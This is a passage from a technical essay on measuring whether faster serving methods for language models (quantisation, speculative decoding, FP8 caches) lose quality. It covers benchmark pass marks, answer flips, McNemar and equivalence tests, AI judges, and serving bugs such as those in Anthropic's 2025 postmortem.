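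MLPerf Inference, MLCommons's speed contest for hardware companies, is much stricter. For the v6.0 round, MLCommons (2026) set separate pass marks for gpt-oss-120b on three benchmarks, including the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. (NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a newer round, v6.1.) *Benchmark Suite Results*, an MLCommons table, gives the rules for the older Llama 2 70B, whose wording has to match reference answers.

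| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| vLLM, lm-eval default | 92% of the stored baseline |
| vLLM, Nemotron 3 Super on GSM8K | 85%, with 93% expected |
| MLPerf, DeepSeek-R1 | 99% of the reference's score |
| MLPerf, gpt-oss-120b on AIME, 8 answers per problem | 82.92% |
| MLPerf, gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, 5 answers per question | 74.95% |
| MLPerf, gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench, 3 answers per problem | 84.68% |
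| MLPerf, Llama 2 70B | 99% or 99.9% of the FP32 score, and replies longer than 90% of the reference's |

NVIDIA lists the minimum exact-match score for DeepSeek-R1 as 81.9132 per cent. The reference must therefore have scored about 82.7 per cent, and a company's score may be up to about 0.8 points lower. MLCommons describes the reference as the FP8 model, but NVIDIA lists it as FP16 in its table.

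The contest gives companies a reason to use up the whole allowance. If a lower-precision kernel is faster and loses half a point, a company that wants to win will use it. MLCommons has added checks against other ways of gaining speed. It times gpt-oss on summaries of medical articles, which need little reasoning, and scores it on hard problems. A company could use an accurate configuration for scoring and a faster, less accurate one for timing, so the timed configuration must also pass GPQA. The average length of the summaries must be within 10 per cent of the reference's, because shorter summaries take less time to generate.

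The length check is fairly loose. The average summary has 1,250 tokens and the limit is 10,240. If one reply in 100 fell into a loop and ran to the limit, the average would rise by about 90 tokens, or 7 per cent, and the version would still pass.

### Flips

When a model is made faster, some of its answers may change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in a total score, so a tester has to give both versions the same questions and compare their answers one by one.

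| | Optimised version right | Optimised version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 760 | 40 |
| Reference wrong | 38 | 162 |

The reference scores 80.0 per cent and the optimised version 79.8, but 78 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues called these changes flips in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024). They found that quantised models scored within two points of the 16-bit original but still behaved differently. According to Kaplan, they also had GPT-4 judge longer replies and found that the models with many flips wrote worse ones.

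Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without any optimisation. Rounding causes some of them, as Xin and colleagues saw when they varied the load on a server. Random sampling causes many more. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the results of two independent attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent when p = 0.9 and 50 per cent when p = 0.5. A benchmark of hard problems will therefore show many flips between two runs of the same model.

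Kaplan compared outcomes on 40 hard problems with checkable answers. Two samples from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7, had the same outcome on only 31 of them. A 4-bit copy had the same outcome as the first sample on 35. Without the second sample from the original model, someone could have mistaken the copy's five changed outcomes for damage.

Kübler and colleagues look instead at the direction of the flips. In the table, 40 of the 78 flips are losses, close to the half expected by chance. If 60 were losses, the optimised version would almost certainly be worse. The next section explains McNemar's test, which quantifies that certainty.

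Flips can matter even when gains and losses nearly balance. If the 40 lost answers were all in Chinese and the 38 gained ones all in English, Chinese users would have a worse model, but the total would look normal. So a tester should count flips separately for each kind of task. Counting flips also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and it only works for tasks with a right answer, which an 800-word explanation doesn't have.

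### Using an AI model as the judge

Many testers use another language model to rate open-ended replies, but such judges are inconsistent. Yagubyan (2026), whom Kaplan cites, had AI judges choose between the same two replies fifty times and found that the preferred reply changed in 13.6 per cent of trials on average. Kaplan, in a draft published in September 2026, addresses this by first checking that the judge measures zero difference when nothing has changed.

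The study uses 220 prompts of five kinds:

- 40 requests for explanations in English, such as why the seasons change
- 40 similar requests in Chinese
- 60 short Python functions to complete
- 40 arithmetic word problems
- 40 hard problems, of which 27 are mathematical (how many zeros 250! ends in, for example) and 13 are programming tasks with hidden tests.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rates each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct). Its input is the prompt and one reply, with no indication of which version produced the reply.

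The unmodified model, in bfloat16, answers every prompt twice to give two reference replies. An optimised version answers once, and its score is its rating minus the average of the two reference ratings. If the reference replies get 7 and 6 and the optimised version's reply gets 5, the score is −1.5. With only one reference reply, every optimised version would look good on a prompt if that reply happened to be poor. In a pilot with a single reference, the scores of different versions on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49, and adding a second reference reduced it to 0.12.

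The two reference samples serve as a null comparison. Both come from the same model, so the average difference between their ratings should be zero however harsh or lenient the judge is. It was −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The difference on a single prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, mostly because the model wrote a better or worse reply on each attempt. The judge added little noise. It gave the same text the same rating 86 per cent of the time, and its ratings of the same text never differed by more than one point. A better judge would therefore hardly narrow the intervals.

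A result that is "not significantly different from zero" may only mean that the test was too small. Kaplan therefore decided in advance that a loss of less than 0.3 points would not matter. A version counts as equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval for its average score lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

### Speculative decoding as a second zero

The two reference samples are a check on the judge, but not on the code that runs the optimised versions. To check that code, Kaplan needed an optimised version that could not differ from the original in quality, and speculative decoding provides one.

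Let p(v) be the full model's probability for token v and q(v) the draft model's. When the draft model proposes v, the engine accepts it with probability

min(1, p(v) / q(v))

If it rejects v, it draws a replacement at random in proportion to

max(0, p(w) − q(w))

over all tokens w. Suppose the full model gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The draft model proposes "Paris" 90 per cent of the time, and the engine accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, so "Paris" appears 60 per cent of the time. It proposes "Lyon" 10 per cent of the time, and the engine always accepts. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases the engine has rejected "Paris", and the replacement is always "Lyon", the only token that the draft model had underrated. "Lyon" therefore appears 40 per cent of the time in total, as the full model requires.

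The same argument works for any vocabulary. An accepted draft produces token v with probability q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)), which equals min(p(v), q(v)). After a rejection, the engine picks v with probability max(0, p(v) − q(v)) divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. That sum equals the chance of a rejection, so the two cancel and the replacement step adds max(0, p(v) − q(v)). The two parts add up to p(v). A bad draft model slows the engine down because more tokens are rejected, but it doesn't change the distribution of the output.

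Kaplan used a 4-bit copy of the model to draft eight tokens at a time. Generating replies this way involves keeping two KV caches, checking several tokens in one pass, removing rejected tokens from the caches and handling the end token specially. An error in any of these would change the output, and the ratings would then differ from the reference's, which in theory can't happen. If the two reference samples agree and only the speculative version differs, the fault is in the generating code. During development, this comparison exposed two defects in Kaplan's code that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Kaplan doesn't describe them, so it's hard to tell whether simpler tests would have found them.

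The rule also casts some doubt on the explanation of the vLLM fault that left Nemotron with a score of 74.2 per cent. SandishKumarHN traced the fault to the draft model, which received an invalid token number and so made poor proposals. Poor proposals alone should have slowed the engine without changing the score. The invalid value, or some other error, must also have affected the tokens the engine accepted.

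The proof assumes exact arithmetic. When Kaplan used the unmodified model as its own draft model, the engine still rejected 0.7 per cent of the drafted tokens, because checking several tokens at once produces different rounding errors than generating them one at a time.

On Qwen, the speculative version scored 0.05 higher than the reference, well within the noise. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the second model in the study, it scored 0.14 lower, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The whole interval is within the bound of 0.3 but below zero. Most of the deficit came from the hard problems, where the speculative replies averaged 1,185 tokens and the reference replies 874. Kaplan repeated the hard problems with the unmodified model as its own draft model and got a difference of −0.16, but the interval was too wide to tell whether rounding was the cause. Another bug in the code would explain the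 result about as well as rounding.

### What the judge found

The table shows the average scores. The quantised versions use NF4 for 4 bits and HQQ for 3 bits. The early-exit version runs only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers for each new token. After every 16 tokens, it recomputes the last 16 cache entries exactly.

| Version | All 220 prompts | English prose | Chinese prose | Python functions | Arithmetic | Hard problems |
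|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, second reference sample against the first | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Qwen, strict speculative decoding | +0.05 | +0.16 | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| Qwen, 3-bit | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.91 | −0.84 | −0.09 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, early exit | −1.07 | −0.69 | −0.66 | −1.02 | −0.44 | −2.54 |
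| Llama, 4-bit | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Llama, 3-bit | −1.84 | −1.49 | −2.02 | −3.11 | −0.09 | −1.86 |

Over all 220 prompts, the 4-bit version of each model is equivalent to the original within the bound. The evidence for individual kinds of task is weaker. On Chinese prose, the 95 per cent interval for the 4-bit Qwen runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so a loss of 0.4 points remains possible. Kaplan's abstract calls the 4-bit output indistinguishable from the original in English and Chinese, but 40 Chinese prompts are too few to establish this for Chinese. Results on the hard problems are noisier still, since two samples from the same model differed by 0.33.

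The 3-bit version is clearly worse, by an amount that depends on the task. On Qwen it lost about 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese prose and 1.1 on the hard problems, but almost nothing on arithmetic. The gap between English and Chinese is barely larger than chance could produce on either model alone, but both models show it, and it agrees with what Marchisio and colleagues found. In the same 3-bit format, Llama's scores fell more than twice as far as Qwen's, with the largest drop on code. Repetition filled 23 per cent of the 3-bit Llama's replies, compared with 7 per cent of the original's.

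The results are much the same on problems that can be checked without a judge. The two reference samples from Qwen solved 19 and 15 of the 27 mathematical problems, the 4-bit version 18, the 3-bit version 12 and the early-exit version 6. On the 13 programming tasks, the reference samples solved 8 and 7, the 4-bit version 6, the 3-bit version 2 and the early-exit version none.

Kaplan had measured the early-exit version before, in a run without random sampling, and predicted from that run a loss of 0.59 points. The predicted loss for a variant that never recomputes the cache was 1.05 points. The actual losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were considerably larger than predicted, probably because the new run used random sampling and included hard problems.

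These results also support comparing tasks rather than probabilities. Kaplan measured an expected acceptance rate of 0.84 between the 3-bit Qwen and the original on English prose, where the loss was 0.46 points. On Llama's code the rate was slightly higher, at 0.86, but the loss was 3.11 points. Across Qwen's 220 replies, the rank correlation between a reply's acceptance rate and its loss in rating was only 0.19. When two versions choose different words in an explanation, both are often acceptable, but in a calculation the other choice is usually a wrong number.

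### Limits of the judged comparison

The judge did well wherever Kaplan could check it. On Qwen's hard problems it gave an average of 6.07 to replies with the right answer and 2.45 to wrong ones, and it rated every wrong one below 6. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated samples of the same replies and ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.80. Opus was stricter by about a third of a point, which is more than the equivalence bound, so ratings from different judges can't go into one comparison. For prose, the only outside check is 32 replies, of all kinds, that Kaplan read by hand. All three AI judges could overlook the same awkward phrasing in Chinese, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

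An average rating can hide rare but severe failures, as can a mean KL divergence. If a speed-up lowered the rating of one reply in 40 from 7 to 1 and left the others alone, the average would fall by 0.15 points, and the version could still count as equivalent. The judge separately marked incoherent replies, and found none among Qwen's 440 reference replies and 4 among the 220 from the 4-bit version. Strict speculative decoding, which should be harmless, had 2, so these counts are too small to show damage.

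Both models have seven or eight billion parameters, and larger models usually tolerate low precision better, so the sizes of the losses won't carry over to them. The 3-bit format is set up without sample text, and methods that use such text to decide which parts of the model to protect may lose less at the same number of bits. Kaplan also generated all the replies on one type of GPU, an RTX 5090, so the study compares kinds of speed-up and doesn't test a production engine under load.

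The prompts are short and stand alone, whereas real users also paste in long documents, call tools and hold conversations over many turns. The overall loss depends on the mix of prompts. The 3-bit Qwen would lose about 0.1 points for a service that only answered arithmetic questions and about 1.1 for one that only handled problems like the hard ones. An operator who knows what users ask can weight the results by kind of task, or replace Kaplan's prompts with a sample of real requests.

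## How small a loss of quality a test can detect

If the reference answers 80 per cent of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and an optimised version answers 79 per cent, the optimisation may have damaged the model, or the difference may be chance. Some critics of benchmarks see such cases as a reason to measure something else. Dutta and colleagues, for example, call any drop of up to two points negligible and count flips instead. Kübler and colleagues reply that the two-point limit is arbitrary. With enough questions, a tester can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a one-point loss is real, and can calculate whether a given test is large enough to do so.

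The scores are noisy because the 1,000 questions are only a sample of those that people could ask. If a version would get 80 per cent of all such questions right, its score on 1,000 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. If the two versions answered different questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so a one-point drop would be weak evidence of a loss of quality.

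Testers can detect a smaller loss by giving both versions the same questions. A set that happens to be hard lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. The scores can differ only because of flips, which are questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

### Counting only the flips

Let b be the number of losses, which are questions that only the reference gets right, and c the number of gains. Over N questions, the score falls by (b − c)/N. Each question adds +1 to this count for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The square of that number is 1 for a flip and 0 for everything else, so if the versions are equally good, the variance per question equals the flip rate f. The standard error of the fall in the score is therefore

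√(f / N)

With separate sets of questions, the standard error would be √(2p(1 − p) / N), where p is the accuracy. In the previous section's example, 78 of 1,000 questions flipped, so the standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for separate sets.

The test that Kübler and colleagues recommend follows from the same idea. The reference's accuracy minus the optimised version's equals the probability of a loss minus the probability of a gain. If the two accuracies are equal, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

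p = Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, for k from b to b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With 78 flips, 40 losses give p = 0.46, so an equally good version would do at least this badly almost half the time. A one-point drop means 44 losses and 34 gains, and p is 0.15. It takes 47 losses, a drop of 1.6 points, to bring p below the usual limit of 0.05. With 60 losses, p is about one in a million. If a test of 10,000 questions gave the same proportions as the one-point drop, with 440 losses and 340 gains, p would be 0.0002.

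The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original test in 1947. It compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a standard distribution and tests for a difference in either direction. Kübler and colleagues' version uses exact coin-toss probabilities. It also tests only for losses, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen.

### A loss of 0.79 points

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, first in bfloat16 and then with the KV cache and attention in FP8. The score fell by 0.79 points, from about 42.4 per cent. The results changed on 2,283 questions (9.03 per cent): 1,241 went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right.

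If the 8-bit version were equally good, about 1,142 of the flips would be losses, with a standard deviation of 24. The actual count is about 100 higher, which is more than four standard deviations (p = 0.000017). Treating the two runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.44 points instead of 0.19. The drop would then be only 1.8 standard errors, which a cautious tester might attribute to chance.

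About half of the loss came from a set of 5,000 hard mathematics problems, where the score fell by two points. On tests of graduate-level science and instruction following, losses and gains were exactly equal.

The reference for all the 8B rows below is the bfloat16 model in vLLM on eight H100 GPUs. The p-values pool all the questions.

| Version | Questions that flipped | Change in score, points | p |
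|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command run again | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8B, one GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| 8B, A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, FP8 weights and activations | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 4.45% | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| 8B, FP8 cache and attention | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
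| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 70B, FP8 cache and attention | 4.18% | −0.29 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.18% | −0.61 | 0.000013 |
| 70B, 4-bit weights | 53.07% | −39.46 | effectively 0 |

The first four changes should do no harm, and none did, although they flipped 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of the answers. When the same command ran twice, 328 of the 331 flips were on the mathematics problems. The model writes out a solution to each of these, so rounding can change the text at many points.

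The FP8 model in the fifth row flipped almost as many answers as the version with the 8-bit cache, but it had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. Kübler and colleagues take a rule from Dutta and colleagues that rejects any version with more than 5 per cent flips. This rule would reject the FP8 model for no good reason, but accept the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations, which did get worse. A rule that allows the score to fall by up to two points would accept even the 4-bit 8B model.

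The 39-point drop in the 4-bit 70B model is obvious without a statistical test. The drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues ran the same weights in the Transformers library, so the fault was probably in vLLM, not the weights. They suggest that developers also run the test on new kernels and speculative decoding code, since any significant loss from a supposedly lossless change points to a bug.

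### When the tests disagree

Pooling all the questions works best when a speed-up does similar harm everywhere. If it damages only one small benchmark, results on the other questions can mask the loss. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two more tests. The max drop test finds the benchmark where losses exceed gains by the most standard deviations, then simulates coin tosses to see how often the worst of six benchmarks would look that bad by chance. Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and combines the six into one. Kübler and colleagues call a loss significant if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05.

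By that rule, the 8B model with 8-bit weights is degraded, though they don't discuss this result. Its pooled p-value is 0.21, but the max drop test gives 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. The main cause is the graduate-level science benchmark, GPQA, with 17 losses and 4 gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, 17 or more losses out of 21 would occur about once in 280 attempts, but with six benchmarks there are six chances for it to happen.

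This may well be a false alarm. The version that stores both the weights and the activations in 8 bits had 27 losses and 24 gains on the same benchmark, and there is no obvious reason for the coarser version to do better. The combined rule can also raise false alarms in up to 15 per cent of sound versions, and the study tested 17 versions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that rankings of several models hold up only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the shared questions. A tester who gets a result like this should repeat the test on new questions before blaming the weights.

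### Choosing the questions

Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, take computing time but don't affect the test's result. If a tester could remove them in advance, b, c and the p-value would stay the same.

Kübler and colleagues tried to predict which questions these are on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions. They had the original model answer every question ten times at a temperature of 0.3, so that random sampling would change some answers. They then discarded the 5,604 questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They report that 6,807 questions remained, although subtraction gives 6,428. The test becomes 43 or 47 per cent shorter, depending on which count is correct.

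The shorter set kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by the 8-bit cache. The number of standard deviations by which losses exceed chance grows with the square root of the number of flips. If the shorter set drops losses and gains in equal proportion, its test is only 6 or 7 per cent less sensitive.

However, the method selects questions on which the model is unsure, and some faults are unrelated to the model's uncertainty. A padding fault that appears at one prompt length would be as likely to cause wrong answers on easy questions as on hard ones. The shorter set is therefore best for comparing many candidates, with the full set as a final check on the one an operator plans to use.

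Asking each question several times also makes a test more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from variation in a model's answers. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the second kind, but that is usually the larger one when two models answer the same questions. Wang's example is a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. A second model's score would have to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored that both models answered the same problems, and by 8 points if it took this into account. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

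Repeated answers should not be counted as extra questions. At temperature zero, ten runs might give identical sets of answers, and adding them up would multiply b and c by ten and shrink the p-value without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues instead average the results for each question and use a permutation test. The test randomly swaps or keeps the two versions' averages for each question, then recalculates the difference in total score. It does this 100,000 times, and the p-value is roughly the share of trials in which the drop is at least as large as the observed drop.

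They applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, which answered each question 24 times. With an FP8 cache, its score fell by 0.16 points, with a p-value of 0.39. A second run of the unmodified model scored 0.47 points higher than the first, so a difference of 0.16 is well within the variation between runs. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000 lowered the score by 7 points, and none of the random trials gave a drop that large.

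### The smallest loss a test can reliably find

A tester can work out before running anything which losses a benchmark is large enough to reveal. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for this purpose. The measured loss has a standard error of √(f / N). To be significant at the 5 per cent level in a test that looks in both directions, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance pushes the measured loss below the true one half the time, so a true loss of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant in only half of all tests. Raising the figure to 80 per cent takes another 0.84 standard errors. The smallest loss that the test can reliably find is therefore about

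2.80 × √(f / N)

With 500 questions and a flip rate of 10 per cent, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect is 2.80 × √(0.1 / 500), or 4.0 points. With a flip rate of 5 per cent it is 2.8 points. The test can still detect smaller losses, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, but it misses them more often. At the 10 per cent flip rate, a loss of 2.8 points would be significant about half the time.

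Zhuang and colleagues also calculate how many questions a test needs to find a loss of a given size.

| Flip rate | Loss of 0.5 points | Loss of 1 point | Loss of 3 points | Loss of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 31,360 | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 62,720 | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. A test on the 30 problems of one AIME competition, where Yuan and colleagues saw such large swings between configurations, can reliably detect only a loss of about 23 points or more at a flip rate of 20 per cent. The 25,282 questions in the 8-bit cache experiment were enough to detect a loss of about 0.5 points.

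The formula also casts some doubt on the claim by Kübler and colleagues that their tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation. Their example is the 70B model with an FP8 cache, which lost 0.29 points on 20,282 questions. If that were the true loss, their one-sided test would detect it only about 65 per cent of the time. The pooled p-value of 0.025 is also weak evidence when it is one of 17 p-values, and Fisher's method gave 0.076.

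Zhuang and colleagues then checked their own experiment, in which four older models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, once in FP16 and once with 4-bit weights. None of the 16 differences reached the 4.0 points the formula requires at a flip rate of 10 per cent. The largest, a drop of 3.2 points for OPT-2.7B, exceeded the 2.8 points required at a flip rate of 5 per cent. Zhuang and colleagues had not kept the results for individual questions, so they had to assume the flip rate and could not tell whether that drop was real.

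The two 7B models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on every benchmark, but these eight losses are not independent evidence of harm because the benchmarks share models. Even pooled, the eight comparisons contain only 4,000 questions, enough to reliably detect a loss of 1.4 points or more at a flip rate of 10 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show whether 4-bit weights harmed these models slightly or not at all.

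More questions don't help if something other than the speed-up differs between the runs. Zhuang and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt on 50 questions, and a single model's scores varied by 2 to 10 points, though each answer was worth 2 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a reply raised one model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent, even though the replies were identical.

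The sample text used to set up the quantisation also matters. In the same paper, Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark, and set up each method five times with different random samples. In five of the eight combinations, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Testing one quantised file therefore provides little evidence about the method that produced it.

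### No detectable loss is not the same as no loss

Any version, however bad, will pass McNemar's test if there are few enough questions. Singh raises this objection to Kübler and colleagues' method, which can detect a loss but can't show that there is none. The equivalence test that Kaplan used for ratings solves this by requiring the whole 90 per cent interval to lie within a margin set in advance.

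Two results from Kübler and colleagues show the difference. The 8B model with FP8 weights and activations gained 0.04 points with a standard error of 0.19, so its interval runs from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.35. A tester can reasonably call it equivalent to the original within half a point. One FP8 version of the 70B model lost 0.20 points and also passed, with a pooled p-value of 0.063, but its interval runs from almost no change to a loss of 0.41 points, so the data are consistent with a small real loss.

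Singh calculates how many questions a test needs to show equivalence within two points, using flip rates from 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The number depends on how often the two versions disagree, so an easy benchmark can need more questions than a hard one.

| Benchmark | Typical flip rate | Questions needed, Singh's formula | Questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing |
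|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

The last column corrects what appears to be an error in Singh's formula, which is meant to give two equally good versions an 80 per cent chance of passing. With the number of questions the formula gives, the new version has a 20 per cent chance of scoring too far below the old one and a 20 per cent chance of scoring too far above it, so it passes only 60 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 39 per cent more questions. GSM8K has only 1,319, which is slightly too few by itself. A margin of one point would take four times as many questions.

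Most published comparisons are inconclusive. Of 309 comparisons of fairly recent quantised Llama models, 17 per cent showed equivalence within two points, 6 per cent showed a significant difference, and about 78 per cent showed neither. In the typical comparison, about five times as many answers flipped as one would expect from the change in score. In 128 cases the score was exactly the same although some answers had changed.

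Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None set a margin in advance or released the question-by-question results a reader would need to run the test. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten used enough questions to test a two-point margin by Singh's formula, so poor reporting was a more common problem than small tests. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which reviews published results on quantised models, found no source that gave standard errors.

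### A detectable loss may not matter

With enough questions, even a tiny loss becomes statistically significant. The p-value for the 8B model with an FP8 cache shows that the loss is real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. The 90 per cent interval for that loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the version is measurably worse than the original but equivalent to it within two points. An operator who needs the memory might reasonably accept the loss, as Kübler and colleagues acknowledge.

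However, a service that mostly answers mathematics questions should look at the two-point loss on the mathematics problems rather than the average of 0.79 over all six benchmarks.

A benchmark can also miss a rare fault. If a share r of prompts fails, the probability that n prompts all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n. *RidgeFill* (2026), a proposal for speeding up prefill, uses this figure to limit what it claims from samples with few or no failures. A new kernel that handles 100 very long prompts without failure could still fail on about 3 per cent of such prompts, which would be 30,000 failures a day in a service that receives a million of them daily.

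## Watching the live service for faults that tests miss

A service with a million requests a day handles about 42,000 an hour, more than the 25,282 questions in Kübler and colleagues' test of the 8-bit cache. Users send prompts that no tester thought of, and the service groups them into unplanned batches and runs them on every type of chip the operator has. No test before release reproduces all of this, which is the best reason to judge a speed-up by its record in live use.

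If a fault spoils 4 requests in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one spoiled reply. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 7,500 prompts.

| Share of requests spoiled | Chance of appearing in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Spoiled replies per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 10,000 |
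| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 33% | 7,500 | 400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 10 |

These figures assume that the tester recognises a spoiled reply, and that the fault affects test prompts as often as it affects users' prompts. The second assumption often fails. If a fault occurs only on a busy server, a million prompts sent one at a time to an idle server won't reveal it.

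### Faults that need traffic or a particular chip

An engine usually claims one large stretch of GPU memory when it starts and divides it into KV cache blocks itself. If a mistake lets one request read or write a block that now belongs to another, the address is still valid, so the GPU reports no error and the reply just gets worse. *KVGuard* (2026) presents a checker for such mistakes and reproduces a series of them in vLLM and SGLang. Two of the SGLang bugs are use-after-free errors, in which the engine keeps using a block it has already released. One appears when SGLang loads stored cache blocks back onto the GPU while giving some requests priority. The other appears when speculative decoding and a required output grammar are used together with a scheduler that overlaps its work with the GPU's. Testing these features one at a time would probably trigger neither bug.

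*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) measures how a bug of this kind affects answers. Fuzzing means sending a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. The researchers ran school mathematics problems ten times in each of three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the bug. The answers went wrong only alongside the trigger request, and the wrong answers stayed identical bit for bit when the researchers varied the trigger's wording. In some cases leftover data changed a decisive step in the model's reasoning. A user who got a wrong answer and tried again when the server was quiet would get the right one.

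Other faults depend on the hardware or on the software beneath the engine. LMSYS Org's *SGLang v0.5.12.post1 is live* (2026) announces a fix for garbled text from DeepSeek V4-Pro on NVIDIA's B200 and B300 chips. Unsloth's *GLM-5.1* warns users not to run its quantised files on version 13.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for GPU programs, because the output is poor. Such faults can also stop the machine, as in *FlashInfer sparse-MLA mbarrier livelock on GB10* (2026), which describes an attention kernel that freezes at random on one type of chip when many new prompts need processing. Operators notice a freeze sooner than garbled text, which goes straight to users.

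### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. In September the company published a detailed explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Fixed or rolled back |
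|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | from 4 September |
| Wrong tokens given high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not published | 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | not published | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

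The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

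These averages understate the harm to some users. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tend to go to the server that answered the first. One user might get bad replies all afternoon while a colleague got none, so the complaints contradicted one another.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English reply, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

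### How the most probable token disappeared

The third bug was in the step that picks a token based on the model's probabilities. Claude uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. On TPUs the model is spread over many chips, which must exchange data to rank the tokens.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the chip's vector processor works natively in FP32, so the XLA compiler converts some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were running at different precisions.

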